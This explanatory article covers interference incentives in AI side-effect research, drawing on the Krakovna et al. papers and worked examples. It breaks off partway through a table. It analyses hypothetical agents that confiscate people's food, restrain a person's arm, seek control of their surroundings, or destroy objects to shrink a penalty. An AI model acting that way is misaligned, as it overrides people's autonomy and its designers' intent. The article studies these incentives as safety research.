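# Interference incentives: why an agent may act on other agents or events to keep its future options open

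## Why reward an agent for what it could still do later?

An interference incentive is a reason, created by an artificial agent's reward, for the agent to stop events unrelated to its task. It can arise when designers reward an agent for keeping future possibilities open. For example, if the reward covers things the agent might later do with a sandwich, a person who eats the sandwich lowers that reward, and the agent can prevent the loss by taking the sandwich away. Researchers noticed the incentive while working on a different problem, machines that do damage on the way to their goal. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), from the AI laboratory DeepMind, described it through examples, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), also from DeepMind, defined it formally.

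Both papers belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to behave from a numerical reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes as a loop in which the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. For example, a household robot might have the task of carrying a box across the living room. The state includes everything that affects what can happen next, such as where the robot and the box are, whether the vase on the floor is whole and what is on the table. The robot can step in any of four directions or stand still. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and action. If the robot walks into the vase, the next state is one in which the vase is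 broken. The reward is 1 when the box arrives and 0 until then.

A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. Researchers compare policies by adding up the rewards each one brings, with every reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. A policy's value function gives the expected total from any state onward. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. One can also treat γ as the chance that the interaction continues after each step, which leaves a chance of 1−γ that it ends there.

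### What the designer leaves out

Suppose the straight line across the living room takes 15 steps and runs through the vase, while the way round takes 17. A robot that learns from the box reward alone will break the vase for a gain of about 0.02. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used the same box and vase to introduce the side effects problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They argued that a reward covering one aspect of a large environment makes the agent indifferent to all the others, so it will accept a major disruption for a tiny advantage. In this literature, a side effect is an unnecessary change that the agent itself causes while doing its task, such as breaking a vase it could have gone round.

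A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it. But the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can write down every such case. Krakovna and colleagues compare the difficulty to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI of how to state everything that an action does not change. Designers usually watch the agent, notice the damage and patch the reward, which is tedious and gives no protection against damage they neither foresaw nor noticed.

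A general remedy may be possible. Amodei and colleagues point out that the same side effects are bad across very different tasks (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both leave the furniture standing), and that random changes to surroundings people have arranged to suit themselves are more likely to hurt than help. Researchers have therefore looked for an auxiliary reward, added to the task reward, that would shape how the agent treats everything outside the task without anyone having to list each thing it should not damage.

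### Paying for the way back

One common auxiliary reward encourages an agent to keep its actions reversible. The idea comes from work on how robots can learn without wrecking themselves. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) called a policy safe if the agent could return to its home state, with at least a chosen probability, whenever its operators recalled it. Their example was a robot helicopter that must be able to land when the experiment ends.

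*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains one policy to do a task and another to undo it. Before each step of the task, the agent checks the estimated value of the undoing policy. If undoing the task looks too unlikely to succeed, the agent drops the planned action and heads back. In a small grid world, raising the threshold for this check from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without lengthening the solution. The aim was to spare people from restoring the scene after every attempt. Researchers still study learning without resets, and *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) provides a benchmark for it.

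Rewarding an agent for what it could still do later can also discourage side effects. A robot rewarded for being able to return to the starting state will walk around a vase rather than break it, because it has no way to restore a broken one.

Reversibility stops working as either a constraint or a reward once the task itself requires an irreversible step. The standard example is making an omelette. An absolute constraint forbids the omelette however large the reward for making it. If reversibility is instead a reward, it drops to zero when the first egg breaks, because the starting state can never be reached again. The robot then loses no further reward if it sets the kitchen on fire, just as breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Krakovna described degrees of reversibility: a box against a wall can still slide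 along it, while a box in a corner is stuck, and a reward that depends only on the starting state is the same for both. This limitation seems serious because much ordinary work uses something up.

### A second task in the same room

According to the 2020 paper, a broken vase matters because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, such as putting flowers in the vase. Ordinary reinforcement learning hides this because the agent never has to work in the state it left behind. As *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the usual arrangement, each episode ends with a reset to a standard starting state, and the next begins independently of how the last one finished. Krakovna and colleagues remove the reset, so the agent faces its current task and then one unknown future task, which starts from whatever state the current task left behind. A real robot would face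 a long series of tasks, but the paper uses only two to keep the mathematics simple.

Each future task i has a goal state gᵢ, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 everywhere else. The goal distance Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps that the best policy for the task needs to get from state s to gᵢ. Since a reward of 1 that is N steps away is worth γ^N now, the most that the agent can expect from task i is

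Vᵢ*(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

where E stands for the expected value, because chance may affect how long the journey takes. This quantity is the attainability of the task. With γ at 0.99, a goal ten steps away has an attainability of 0.90. If a door on the way jams for good half of the time, the figure is 0.45. If the agent can never reach the goal, N is infinite and the attainability is 0. A vase that the robot could glue together again over many steps therefore counts as a partial loss.

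According to the paper, all-or-nothing goals like these can stand in for real work because more complex tasks often break down into simple ones. For example, a robot that has spared two vases can also do a job that needs both.

The future task reward is the average attainability over all the tasks that might come next, with two further factors:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ*(s)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. Krakovna and colleagues make F uniform, so every possible state of the environment is an equally likely goal and the designer does not have to list any. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS objected that a robot in a museum would need a future task for every statue. A uniform F does in principle supply these tasks, since the possible goals include the states in which a given statue is standing. But it gives the same weight to states nobody would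 ever want. On AXRP, Krakovna doubted that any useful measure of impact could do without information about human preferences. She recalled an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Whether this matters depends on whether the water was special to someone. F could be changed to weight the options by human preferences, and the 2020 paper suggests learning F from human feedback as a next step.

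D(s) accounts for when the future task begins. In a terminal state, where the current task is over, the future task begins for certain and D is 1. In every other state D is 1−γ, the chance that the interaction ends at that step. Moldovan and Abbeel had used the same conversion, replacing a reward given at a random stopping time with a reward at every step, multiplied by 1−γ. If the task ends at step T, the reward at each earlier step t has weight γ^t(1−γ) and the final one has weight γ^T, and these weights add up to 1. Over an episode, the agent therefore receives β times a weighted average of the attainability along its route. Without D, it would receive the full amount at every step and could get more reward by never finishing.

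β sets the importance of future tasks relative to the current one. At zero the agent ignores them. If β is very high the agent hoards, which is what another NeurIPS reviewer had in mind in asking whether it would ever use eggs for breakfast when it might need them later for a cake. The answer in the paper is a rule for choosing β: take the highest value at which the agent still completes its current task. That does prevent the paralysis, though someone has to run the agent at a range of values (the paper's experiments tried eight, from 0.3 to 1000) and check that it still does its job.

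In the living room example, suppose for simplicity that there are only four future tasks, all equally likely and all ten steps away from where the robot puts down the box, and that one of them is putting flowers in the vase. The average attainability at the end is 0.90 if the vase is whole and 0.68 if it is broken. Counting only the reward given at the end, and discounting it for the length of the route, going around the vase lowers the robot's task reward by about 0.017 and adds about 0.18β, so any β above roughly 0.1 is enough to save the vase.

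Reversibility is a special case of this formula. If the only future task, with F equal to 1, is to reach the starting state, the formula rewards the agent for being able to return there. A uniform F includes that task among the others, so the future task reward penalises everything that the reversibility reward penalises, though with only a small weight on the return itself. The difference shows after the eggs are broken. The robot can no longer return to the start or do any task that needs those particular eggs, but it can still do the tasks that need the pans, the stove or the rest of the kitchen. A fire would make most of those tasks impossible, so the robot still has a lot of future task reward to lose.

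### When somebody else removes the option

This works as long as the robot is the only thing in the room that changes anything. The formula depends only on the state of the world, not on how the world got into that state.

Now suppose a person is sitting at the table with a sandwich, an example Krakovna used on AXRP. If the robot doesn't interfere, the person eats the sandwich, and every future task that involves it becomes unattainable. The arithmetic is the same as for the vase if one of the four future tasks needs the sandwich instead. If the robot crosses the room in 15 steps, the person eats the sandwich and the average attainability falls to 0.68. If the robot spends two extra steps taking the sandwich away, the average stays at 0.90. The robot again loses 0.017 in reward from the extra steps and gains 0.18β, so a β high enough to make it walk around the vase is also high enough to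 make it take the person's sandwich.

In this example no choice of β separates the two cases. Nor is there an easy way out through F. A designer could strike the sandwich from the list of future tasks, and the robot would then have no reason to take it, but it would also have no reason not to sweep it onto the floor. (It would also bring back the chore of deciding item by item what the robot should care about.)

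In 2016, Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing an agent for the distance between the present state and the initial one. They warned that such an agent would resist every source of change, including natural processes and the actions of other agents. The future task reward is much more precise, since it falls further for a burning kitchen than for a broken egg, but it has the same problem. A side effect is by definition something the agent causes, whereas this reward falls whenever an option disappears, whatever the cause. In the living room, the robot loses as much reward when the person eats lunch as when the vase breaks.

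## What exactly counts as interference?

Designers need a standard for what the agent should do when it has no reason to act, so that they can distinguish the eaten lunch from the broken vase. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues use a baseline policy, written π′, which is a default course of action such as standing still. They assume that the agent should depart from this policy only to complete its current task, so departing for any other purpose counts as interference. If a robot's task is to deliver the box, crossing the living room to do so is not interference, but going to the table to take the sandwich is.

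Purposes are hard to observe, though, because a robot with both a task reward and an auxiliary reward receives their sum at each step, and one movement can serve both. The 2020 paper therefore removes the task. Its no-reward process keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and starting state s₀ of the original environment, but sets the task reward to 0 everywhere. If the agent can still gain by leaving the default, the auxiliary reward must be the cause. Krakovna said on AXRP that an agent nobody has asked to do anything should do nothing, rather than take people's sushi.

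The no-reward value W of a policy π is the discounted auxiliary reward that it collects in this process:

W(π, s₀) = E[r_aux(s₀) + γ·r_aux(s₁) + γ²·r_aux(s₂) + …]

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that the policy leads to. There is an interference incentive if and only if some policy π_int exists for which

W(π_int, s₀) > W(π′, s₀)

In other words, the incentive exists when following the default is not the best way to collect auxiliary reward.

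In the living room example, suppose the robot has no box to carry and the person finishes eating the sandwich after 20 steps. The four future tasks are the same, and one of them needs the sandwich. If the robot stands still, the average attainability is 0.90 until the sandwich is gone and 0.68 from then on, which gives a W of about 0.72β. If it takes the sandwich at once and keeps it within reach, W is about 0.90β. There is an interference incentive because standing still gives a lower W. Any shortfall counts, however small, but a tie does not. Since β multiplies both values, the incentive exists at any β above zero.

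The incentive does depend on the agent's abilities. If the robot is too slow to reach the table before the person has finished, no policy does better than standing still, so the robot has no incentive to interfere, though a faster robot in the same room would.

Chance complicates the definition. In an example from the 2020 paper, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not stop the person when this would happen, or break the vase itself when it would not. Averaging over all occasions blurs these requirements, because the default outcome becomes neither a whole vase nor a broken one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest holding the random events fixed. A simulator generates them from a number called a seed, so one can ask whether the baseline policy is optimal given that seed. It is unclear how anyone could do this outside a simulation, and Krakovna told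 AXRP that she did not find this solution very satisfying.

### From clinginess to interference

Krakovna (2018) described the idea before the definition existed. *AI Safety*, a blog post from early June of that year, warned that an agent rewarded for keeping its starting state reachable would try to prevent every irreversible event around it, including people eating food. Ten days later, the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, called a similar problem "clinginess" in *Worrying about the Vase*. The post proposed a method called whitelisting, in which designers show the agent examples of acceptable changes to objects and the agent is penalized for any other kind of change.

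The agent could also reduce its penalty by preventing other people from making changes. TurnTrout called an agent clingy when it "not only stops itself from having certain effects, but also stops you". The easiest way to avoid penalties might be to put every relevant object into protective storage and then pursue its goal without disturbing them.

In the discussion under *Worrying about the Vase*, a commenter named Abram called clinginess the most damning flaw of the proposed safeguard. Abram argued that a safeguard should not make a well-behaved AI worse, and that this one would give such an AI a reason to reduce the impact of everything in the universe. Another commenter described clinginess as an incentive to interfere with irreversible processes, and suggested penalizing only changes the agent caused that would not have happened by default. That comment already contains the main elements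 of the 2020 definition.

The relative reachability paper, by Krakovna and colleagues, adopted the word "interference" for cases where an agent acts on other agents or on processes in the environment to prevent irreversible changes. Its example was the Sushi environment, in which a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer and the agent can knock the dish off the belt. The paper gave no formula for interference, and its conclusion called for theoretical work on such incentives. Krakovna later said on AXRP that for a while the example was all she had, and that other researchers who used the environment did not always interpret it as she intended. The 2020 definition was partly an attempt to clear this up.

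Interference is also broader than clinginess. A clingy agent stops things from happening, but under the comparison of W values, any departure from the default that benefits the agent counts as interference, including starting something or speeding it up.

### Side effects, offsetting and actual behaviour

A robot that breaks a vase on its way across the room causes a side effect but does not interfere. It left the default only to deliver the box. Taking the sandwich is interference because the robot goes out of its way to do it. The categories overlap, since a confiscated sandwich is also a change that the robot caused and its task did not require. But the motives come from different places. Without an auxiliary reward, W is 0 for every policy, so there can be no interference incentive, and yet the robot is as careless with vases as before. (An ordinary task reward may give an agent similar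 reasons to control its surroundings, but the definition excludes these by setting that reward to zero.)

Offsetting means undoing the effects of one's own earlier actions to return to the baseline state, which is the state the world would be in had the agent followed the baseline policy. For example, an agent might earn a reward by lifting a vase off a conveyor belt, then put it back so that it breaks, as it would have by default. Interference instead moves the world away from the baseline state. The W test can miss offsetting because, if the default is already the best policy when there is no task, an agent without a task has nothing to undo. Offsetting then appears only once the task reward is restored.

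An agent can have an interference incentive without acting on it. If the robot has its box again and β is 0.05, saving the sandwich adds about 0.009 in auxiliary reward, but the two extra steps lower its return by 0.017, so the robot leaves the person alone. The incentive is still there, and the robot would act on it if β were high enough or the detour short enough.

An agent can also interfere without having an incentive to. In the original Sushi environment, the agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocked the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent with no penalty usually, but not always, left the dish alone, although it had nothing to gain from moving it. In the 2020 version, the route that disturbs the dish is longer. An agent that takes this route gives up some task reward, which makes its behaviour much better evidence of an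 incentive.

Sushi also shows why testing a reward in one environment can't rule out an interference incentive in others. An agent rewarded for being able to return to its starting state had no reason to save the dish in this environment, although that reward would be expected to give it one. Krakovna explained on AXRP that the agent can't return to the original arrangement of agent and dish whatever it does, so every policy gets the same reward. By the 2020 definition, the reward therefore creates no interference incentive in Sushi. It could easily create one in a room where the starting state can be preserved.

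The definition has a more serious gap once the task reward is added back. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that it concerns only which policy is best when there is no task. It does not determine how the auxiliary reward ranks the other policies, and the agent must choose among those once its task requires it to move. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for standing still, 0.5 for crossing the room and taking the sandwich, and 0.4 for crossing the room and leaving it. Standing still is best, so under this definition there is no interference incentive. But if the robot also receives a large reward for delivering the box, and both routes take equally long, it will take the sandwich. Krakovna accepted the point, calling her proposal a "candidate definition" that was "not quite right", and said she had not got far in working out what the incentives should be when there is a task.

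### Rescues, frost and locked doors

The same action can count as interference in one setting and not in another. In her 2018 post, Krakovna used a conveyor belt in two tests. In one, the agent was rewarded for taking a vase off the belt before it broke. In the other, the belt carried sushi, and the agent got no reward for touching it. Taking the sushi was interference, but rescuing the vase was not, because that was the agent's task. If the agent had a different task and rescued the vase only to keep future tasks possible, that would also be interference, even if the owner were pleased.

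The formula is broader than the verbal definition here. With the task reward at zero, it cannot distinguish a vase the agent is supposed to rescue from one it is not. The future task reward favours the rescue in either case, so the W test finds an interference incentive even when the designer asked for the rescue and the incentive happens to agree with the task.

Suppose a person is about to burn the only copy of a manuscript, and a robot with an unrelated task takes hold of the person's arm. If some future task needs the manuscript, this raises W and counts as interference under the definition, whoever owns the manuscript. Most people would probably welcome the interference if the manuscript belonged to somebody else, but fewer would if it were the person's own diary.

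It also gives the same answer when no person is involved. Suppose a robot covers a plant on a freezing night, without instructions, to keep tasks involving the plant possible. That robot has departed from standing still, just like the robot in the manuscript example. The mathematics represents both a person with a match and a night of frost through the transition probabilities, and nothing in W indicates that the person has wishes of their own.

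Interference can also mean enabling something rather than preventing it. Suppose a caretaker will unlock a workshop at noon, but the robot unlocks it at nine. The robot has interfered, because tasks in the workshop become attainable three hours earlier and W rises. The gain is larger if nobody was going to unlock the door. "Interference" may sound like an odd word for unlocking a room full of garden tools, but it sounds less odd if the room is a pharmacy.

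All of these answers depend on the baseline policy. If the designers choose a default in which the robot makes an evening round and covers the plants, covering them no longer departs from that default. A robot that skipped the plants to get more auxiliary reward would then be interfering.

### Should the definition ignore harm?

Whether an action counts as interference does not depend on whether anyone ends up better or worse off. Krakovna and colleagues intend the baseline to represent what happens by default, even if that is neither safe nor effective. They accept that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but say the agent does not cause these outcomes, so they are not side effects of its actions.

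One reason to leave harm out is that a definition that depended on it would need much of the list that a general auxiliary reward was meant to make unnecessary. Such a definition would also raise hard questions about responsibility. TurnTrout imagined several ways to cause a small forest fire in California, from lighting it to persuading someone else to light it to setting off a long chain of accidents, and found no clear line between them. In every version, the fire happens if and only if you act. The 2020 definition avoids these questions by taking a default as given and comparing two numbers.

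Interference can also conflict with people's autonomy, a connection Krakovna made on AXRP. People are often entitled to use up or destroy what belongs to them, and an agent that stops them whenever an option is about to disappear does not respect this. She added that an agent with an interference incentive may have reason to seek control over its surroundings, so that nothing changes and people can't close off any options. Even welcome rescues are therefore less reassuring, because a robot that saves the manuscript for the sake of future tasks might also stop its owner from burning old receipts.

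But autonomy is a reason to object to restraining people, and it doesn't obviously apply to frost. A definition based on autonomy would have to distinguish people from the rest of the environment. *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* (2018), TurnTrout's follow-up to the whitelisting post, tried to do this. It traced clinginess partly to modelling people as objects in the world, and proposed a penalty that covered the agent's own effects but exempted what people chose to do, even in response to the agent. This removed the clinginess, but it also let the agent avoid penalties by getting people to do damage for it. Closing that loophole would require a way to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who decides to break it after seeing what the agent did. After this attempt, TurnTrout was more pessimistic about finding a concise solution that avoids value judgments about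 acceptable influence.

Neutrality therefore seems reasonable when "interference incentive" names a property of a reward. A designer who finds such an incentive knows that the auxiliary reward gives the agent reasons to act apart from the task, and can then decide whether any of those actions belong in the task. A rule of conduct against interference would be much harder to defend, because a robot could follow it by standing still while someone is about to drink drain cleaner by mistake.

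## Under what conditions does the incentive arise?

An auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive whenever some policy gets more of it than the baseline policy does. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) show how easily this happens with an example that has only two states, x₀ and x₁. The example is abstract, but x₀ can be thought of as a table with food on it and x₁ as the same table after somebody has eaten the food. Action a lets the person eat, which moves the world from x₀ to x₁. Action b keeps the world in x₀, for instance by moving the plate out of reach. Once the food is gone, neither action brings it back. The baseline policy always chooses a.

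There are two possible future tasks, one for each state. Task 0 needs the food to be there, and task 1 needs the table to be clear. The attainability of each task depends on how many steps away it is:

| State | Task 0 (food present) | Task 1 (food gone) |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 1 | γ |
| x₁ | 0 | 1 |

The 0 is there because eating the food is irreversible, and the γ because an agent in x₀ can still reach a clear table in one step by letting the meal go ahead.

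Neither state is terminal, so D is 1−γ throughout, and the auxiliary reward at each step is (1−γ)β times the average attainability. Both policies start in x₀ and collect the same first reward. From then on the default policy is always in x₁ and the holding policy is always in x₀. Adding up the discounted rewards after the first one gives

default: γβ · F(1)

holding: γβ · [F(0) + γF(1)]

Holding is therefore better if and only if

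F(0) > (1−γ) · F(1)

With γ at 0.9, β at 1 and both tasks equally likely, the agent gets an auxiliary reward of 0.45 under the default and 0.855, nearly double, if it keeps the food from the person. The shared first reward adds 0.095 to each.

Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the condition can also be written as F(0) > (1−γ)/(2−γ). At a γ of 0.9, the agent has an incentive to hold on to the food if there is more than about a 9% chance that the next task will need it. At 0.99 the threshold is about 1%. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the incentive arises for most distributions of future tasks, and that only a distribution heavily in favour of task 1 avoids it. (Their remedy, comparing the agent with the default, changes this calculation.)

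Even below the threshold, the agent lacks an incentive to interfere only because the default already clears the table as fast as possible. Suppose instead that the person would leave the food for 20 steps before eating it, and that the agent could throw it away at once. With γ = 0.9 and a 5% chance of task 0, the average attainability is 0.905 while the food is there and 0.95 once it is gone, so the agent gains by interfering, this time by throwing the food away.

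### From two states to other events

Krakovna and colleagues derive the condition only for this small world. A more general one follows from their formulas in a few lines, though it is not a theorem in the paper. Let A(x) be the average attainability from state x:

A(x) = Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ*(x)

Suppose an event would move the world from x₀ to x₁ at the next step, after which nothing else would change, and the agent can keep the world in x₀ instead. The same sum as before shows that holding adds

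γβ · [A(x₀) − A(x₁)]

to the no-reward value W. In the example this is 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.5), or 0.405, which is the difference between 0.855 and 0.45. The agent therefore has an incentive to hold off the event if the average attainability is higher without it.

Many events can be held off for a while and then allowed to happen. A robot that has put a sandwich on a high shelf can hand it back later. If releasing the event takes one step, any task the agent could do from x₁ it can also do from x₀, with a delay of one step at most. This means that Vᵢ*(x₀) ≥ γVᵢ*(x₁) for every task. Subtracting γA(x₁) from both sides of A(x₀) > A(x₁) then gives

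Σᵢ F(i) · [Vᵢ*(x₀) − γVᵢ*(x₁)] > (1−γ) · A(x₁)

Each bracket on the left measures how much better placed the agent is for a task than it would be if it had to release the event first, and is never negative. The right side is the loss from being one step further from everything possible after the event. In the two-state example, the bracket is 1 for task 0 and 0 for task 1, which recovers F(0) > (1−γ)F(1).

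### Why patient agents need so little reason

The threshold falls so quickly as γ rises because the right side of the inequality shrinks towards zero, while the left side need not shrink. Attainability is never above 1, so the right side is at most 1−γ, which falls as the agent becomes more patient. Suppose one future task takes n steps from x₀ and is impossible from x₁. It contributes F(i)·γⁿ to the left side, and this contribution rises towards F(i) as γ approaches 1. However unlikely the task is, it alone makes holding worthwhile once the agent is patient enough.

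For a task ten steps away, a probability of about 1.1% is enough to create the incentive at a γ of 0.99, even if the event leaves every other task as easy as it could be. At a γ of 0.999, about 0.1% is enough. So the permanent loss of a single option is enough to give a patient agent the incentive, because holding off the event takes away almost none of its other options. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which agents with ordinary goals tend to avoid states they can never leave.

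"Patience" is slightly misleading here, because γ sets both how much attainability falls with distance and how much the agent cares about later rewards. Only the first effect matters for the threshold. Krakovna and colleagues separated the two in the relative reachability paper by giving reachability its own discount factor, γᵣ, which they tested at 0.99 and 1. If γᵣ is 1, a distant goal counts as much as a near one, so an agent rewarded for reachability in the two-state world gains from holding whenever F(0) is above zero, even if it heavily discounts its own future rewards. That discounting makes the gain smaller but doesn't change which policy is better.

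### When the event can't be postponed

The argument depends on the agent being able to release the event later. Suppose a baker is about to put dough in the oven. One possible future task needs the dough, and another needs the bread. If the oven stays hot all day, a robot that holds back the dough keeps both tasks possible, since it can have bread one step after releasing the dough. This is the two-state example, and at a γ of 0.9 the robot has an incentive to interfere if the dough task is more than 9% likely.

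If the oven is instead about to go cold for good, holding back the dough means there will never be any bread. The attainability of the bread task is then 0 rather than γ, and the robot gains by holding back the dough only if F(dough) > F(bread). With two tasks, the threshold rises from 9% to 50%, however patient the robot is. It rises because blocking the event now eliminates the option it would have opened, whereas before it only delayed that option by one step.

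More generally, as γ approaches 1, the average attainability from a state approaches the share of future tasks that the agent can still do at all. Delaying an event that can still happen later never reduces this share, but preventing one permanently may raise or lower it. For example, if F is uniform over states, a robot that could save a vase only by sealing it in a case forever might get more reward by letting it break. This could happen if the robot could move the shards around afterwards, because they can lie in many more arrangements than a whole vase can.

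### What has to be true

In plain words, an agent has an incentive to stop an event when four things are true:

1. By default, the event would make some future tasks harder or impossible.
2. The agent can do something about it.
3. Those tasks carry weight in F.
4. The tasks that the event makes easier do not make up for the loss.

Each of these conditions can fail. An event can use something up without reducing attainability. If the person eats one sandwich from a large stack, the remaining ones may serve almost any future task equally well. And if the robot can fetch another sandwich in three steps, attainability at a γ of 0.99 falls by only about 3%. But the formula accounts only for the number of steps, not for other drawbacks of fetching the sandwich. Krakovna and colleagues point out this limitation in their discounted reachability measure, which treats a state one step away as close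 even if getting there brings a large negative reward. The future task reward measures distance in the same way, so a sandwich three steps away counts as an easy replacement even if it costs a thousand pounds.

The incentive can arise even when the agent's influence is quite weak. If the agent can only delay the meal, it still collects the higher reward during the delay. At a γ of 0.99, a delay of ten steps is worth roughly a tenth as much as preventing the meal altogether, provided the agent could still do the tasks involving the food during that time. The incentive is absent only if the agent can't delay the meal, or if acting would eliminate more options than it preserves.

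The agent may also be able to affect the event but unable to preserve the state it gets rewarded for. This was true of the reversibility agent that left the sushi alone. According to the blog post *designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, its penalty was always at the maximum, which made it equivalent to a fixed penalty for every step. The agent therefore had a reason to finish quickly, but saving the dish would not have reduced the penalty. The post calls leaving the sushi alone the right behaviour "arguably, for the wrong reason". A broader F would remove this protection, because the starting arrangement would be only one goal among many and the agent could still preserve the others by moving the dish.

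The incentive depends on the weight of the lost tasks. If there are no future tasks, the auxiliary reward is zero everywhere and the agent has nothing to protect. On AXRP, Krakovna described such a case as a "throwaway environment", where the agent only has to cross the room and side effects would not matter either.

A uniform F gives a single object a lot of weight, even though it spreads the probability over many states. Suppose a room has 25 squares, the robot can stand on any of them, and a sandwich is either on the table or gone. There are 50 states, and 25 of them include the sandwich, so half the future tasks become impossible when the person eats it. If the sandwich could instead lie on any of the 25 squares, there would be 625 states with the sandwich and only 25 without it, and eating it would rule out about 96% of the future tasks. A uniform F therefore gives an object more weight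 the more places it could be, which has little to do with how much anyone wants it.

A NeurIPS reviewer asked Krakovna and colleagues whether they had made sure that all goal states were reachable. Goals that the agent can't reach from either x₀ or x₁ add nothing to A in either state, so they don't affect which state is better, but they do shrink the difference between the two. If half the goals are unreachable from both states, preventing the meal is worth half as much, and β must be twice as high to have the same effect. Including impossible tasks in F makes interference less likely in practice but doesn't remove the incentive.

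A more realistic F would probably narrow the incentive. Another reviewer remarked that people constantly take likely next tasks into account, for example by leaving a cutting board unwashed when they are about to chop more vegetables. They protect the board for a few minutes and don't guard every object in the kitchen. A robot with the same expectations would leave most events alone but still interfere with those that threatened a likely task. For example, it might take the board from someone who had come to wash it.

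The last condition, that new options do not make up for the lost ones, depends more than the others on whether the agent can postpone the event. If it can, the new options are still available one step later, so for a patient agent they rarely outweigh the lost ones. New options can easily outweigh the lost ones when the event is a chance that won't come again, like the last hot oven.

### From incentive to behaviour

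All of these conditions concern a world without a task. Once the agent has a task, it acts on the incentive only if

β × (gain in discounted attainability) > task reward lost on the detour

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. Krakovna and colleagues used these values in their Box environment, where the agent has to push a box out of its way. The direct route takes 10 steps. A 12-step route also lets the robot remove a dish that a person would otherwise eat at step 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the detour lowers the robot's discounted return by about 2.7, of which about 0.9 comes from reaching the goal later and about 1.8 from the two extra steps.

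Suppose every future task has an attainability of 0.8 while it remains possible, and half of them need the dish. If the robot takes the direct route, the person eats the dish and average attainability falls to 0.4. If it takes the detour, the average stays at 0.8. The difference of 0.4 begins at step 10, so its discounted value is about 0.36. The robot therefore removes the dish if 0.36β is greater than 2.7, that is, if β is above about 7.5. Of the eight values of β tested in the 2020 paper, the robot would leave the person's meal alone at the three lowest (0.3, 1 and 3) and remove it at the other five, which range from 10 to 1000.

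The probability of the event also matters. On AXRP, Krakovna mentioned a person who comes in and eats the sushi only 10% of the time. If the robot has to choose its route before it knows whether the person will come, the expected gain from the detour is a tenth as large, so β has to be above about 75. The incentive itself exists at any probability above zero. If the two routes are equally long, any positive β is enough.

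Keeping β low to avoid interference would also have left the vase unprotected in the living room example. The 2020 paper's rule favors high values, because it selects the highest β at which the agent still completes its task. The rule doesn't exclude values at which the robot removes the dish, since the robot still reaches its goal, only two steps later. If the robot's destination is as good a place to start future tasks as anywhere else on the route, the robot will complete its task even with β at 1000, so the rule selects 1000.

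The machine-learning software company Weights & Biases hosts a guide to SafeLife, a set of test environments for side effects. The guide considers a crude penalty for any change in the environment. If the penalty is too large, the agent may lose interest in its main task. It may also try to destroy the objects that generate random patterns, because removing them would leave less change to penalize.

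## Does comparing the agent with a default course of action remove the incentive?

In the living room, no value of β made the robot both spare the vase and leave the person's sandwich alone. If the robot had stood still, the vase would have survived but the sandwich would not. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues use this difference to limit the reward to options that would have stayed open by default.

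To find out which options those are, they add an imaginary reference agent. It starts where the real agent starts and follows the baseline policy in its own copy of the world. After T steps the real agent is in some state s, and the reference agent is in the baseline state s′. The algorithm then draws a future task, and both agents head for its goal by the best policy for that task. Whichever arrives first waits for the other. The reward of 1 comes only once both have arrived, so the slower journey sets the discount:

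Vᵢ*(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

The factors β, D and F are unchanged. This expression is the value of the joint journey (Proposition 1 in the paper). If both agents are at the goal, both distances are 0 and the value is 1. Otherwise, each step brings every agent still on its way closer by 1, so the longer distance falls by 1 and the value rises by a factor of 1/γ.

In a deterministic world, where each action always has the same result, the distances are fixed numbers. Because γ is below 1, the larger exponent gives the smaller power:

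Vᵢ*(s, s′) = min(Vᵢ*(s), Vᵢ*(s′))

For each future task, the agent gets credit for how attainable the task is for itself or for the reference agent, whichever is smaller. It therefore gets no extra credit for making a task more attainable than it is for the reference agent.

Suppose again that every goal still possible is ten steps away for both robots. The reference robot has stood still, so in its world the vase is whole and the person has eaten the sandwich. If the real robot breaks the vase, the flower task drops from 0.90 to 0, as before. If it takes the sandwich away, the sandwich task stays at 0, because the reference robot can never complete it. The detour to the table still reduces the task reward by 0.017, but now brings no reward in return, however high β is.

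The filter also removes the reward for making options available early. If the caretaker would have unlocked the workshop at noon, a robot gains nothing by unlocking it at nine, because it still has to wait for the reference robot, which can't enter until noon.

### The two-state example with the filter

In the example with the plate of food, with γ at 0.9, β at 1 and both tasks equally likely, holding the food used to earn 0.855 after the shared first reward, against 0.45 for the default of letting the person eat. The reference agent is in x₁, where the food is gone, from the first step on, which changes the figures:

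| Policy | Task 0 (food present) | Task 1 (food gone) | Average | Auxiliary reward after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | min(0, 0) = 0 | min(1, 1) = 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Holding | min(1, 0) = 0 | min(0.9, 1) = 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.405 |

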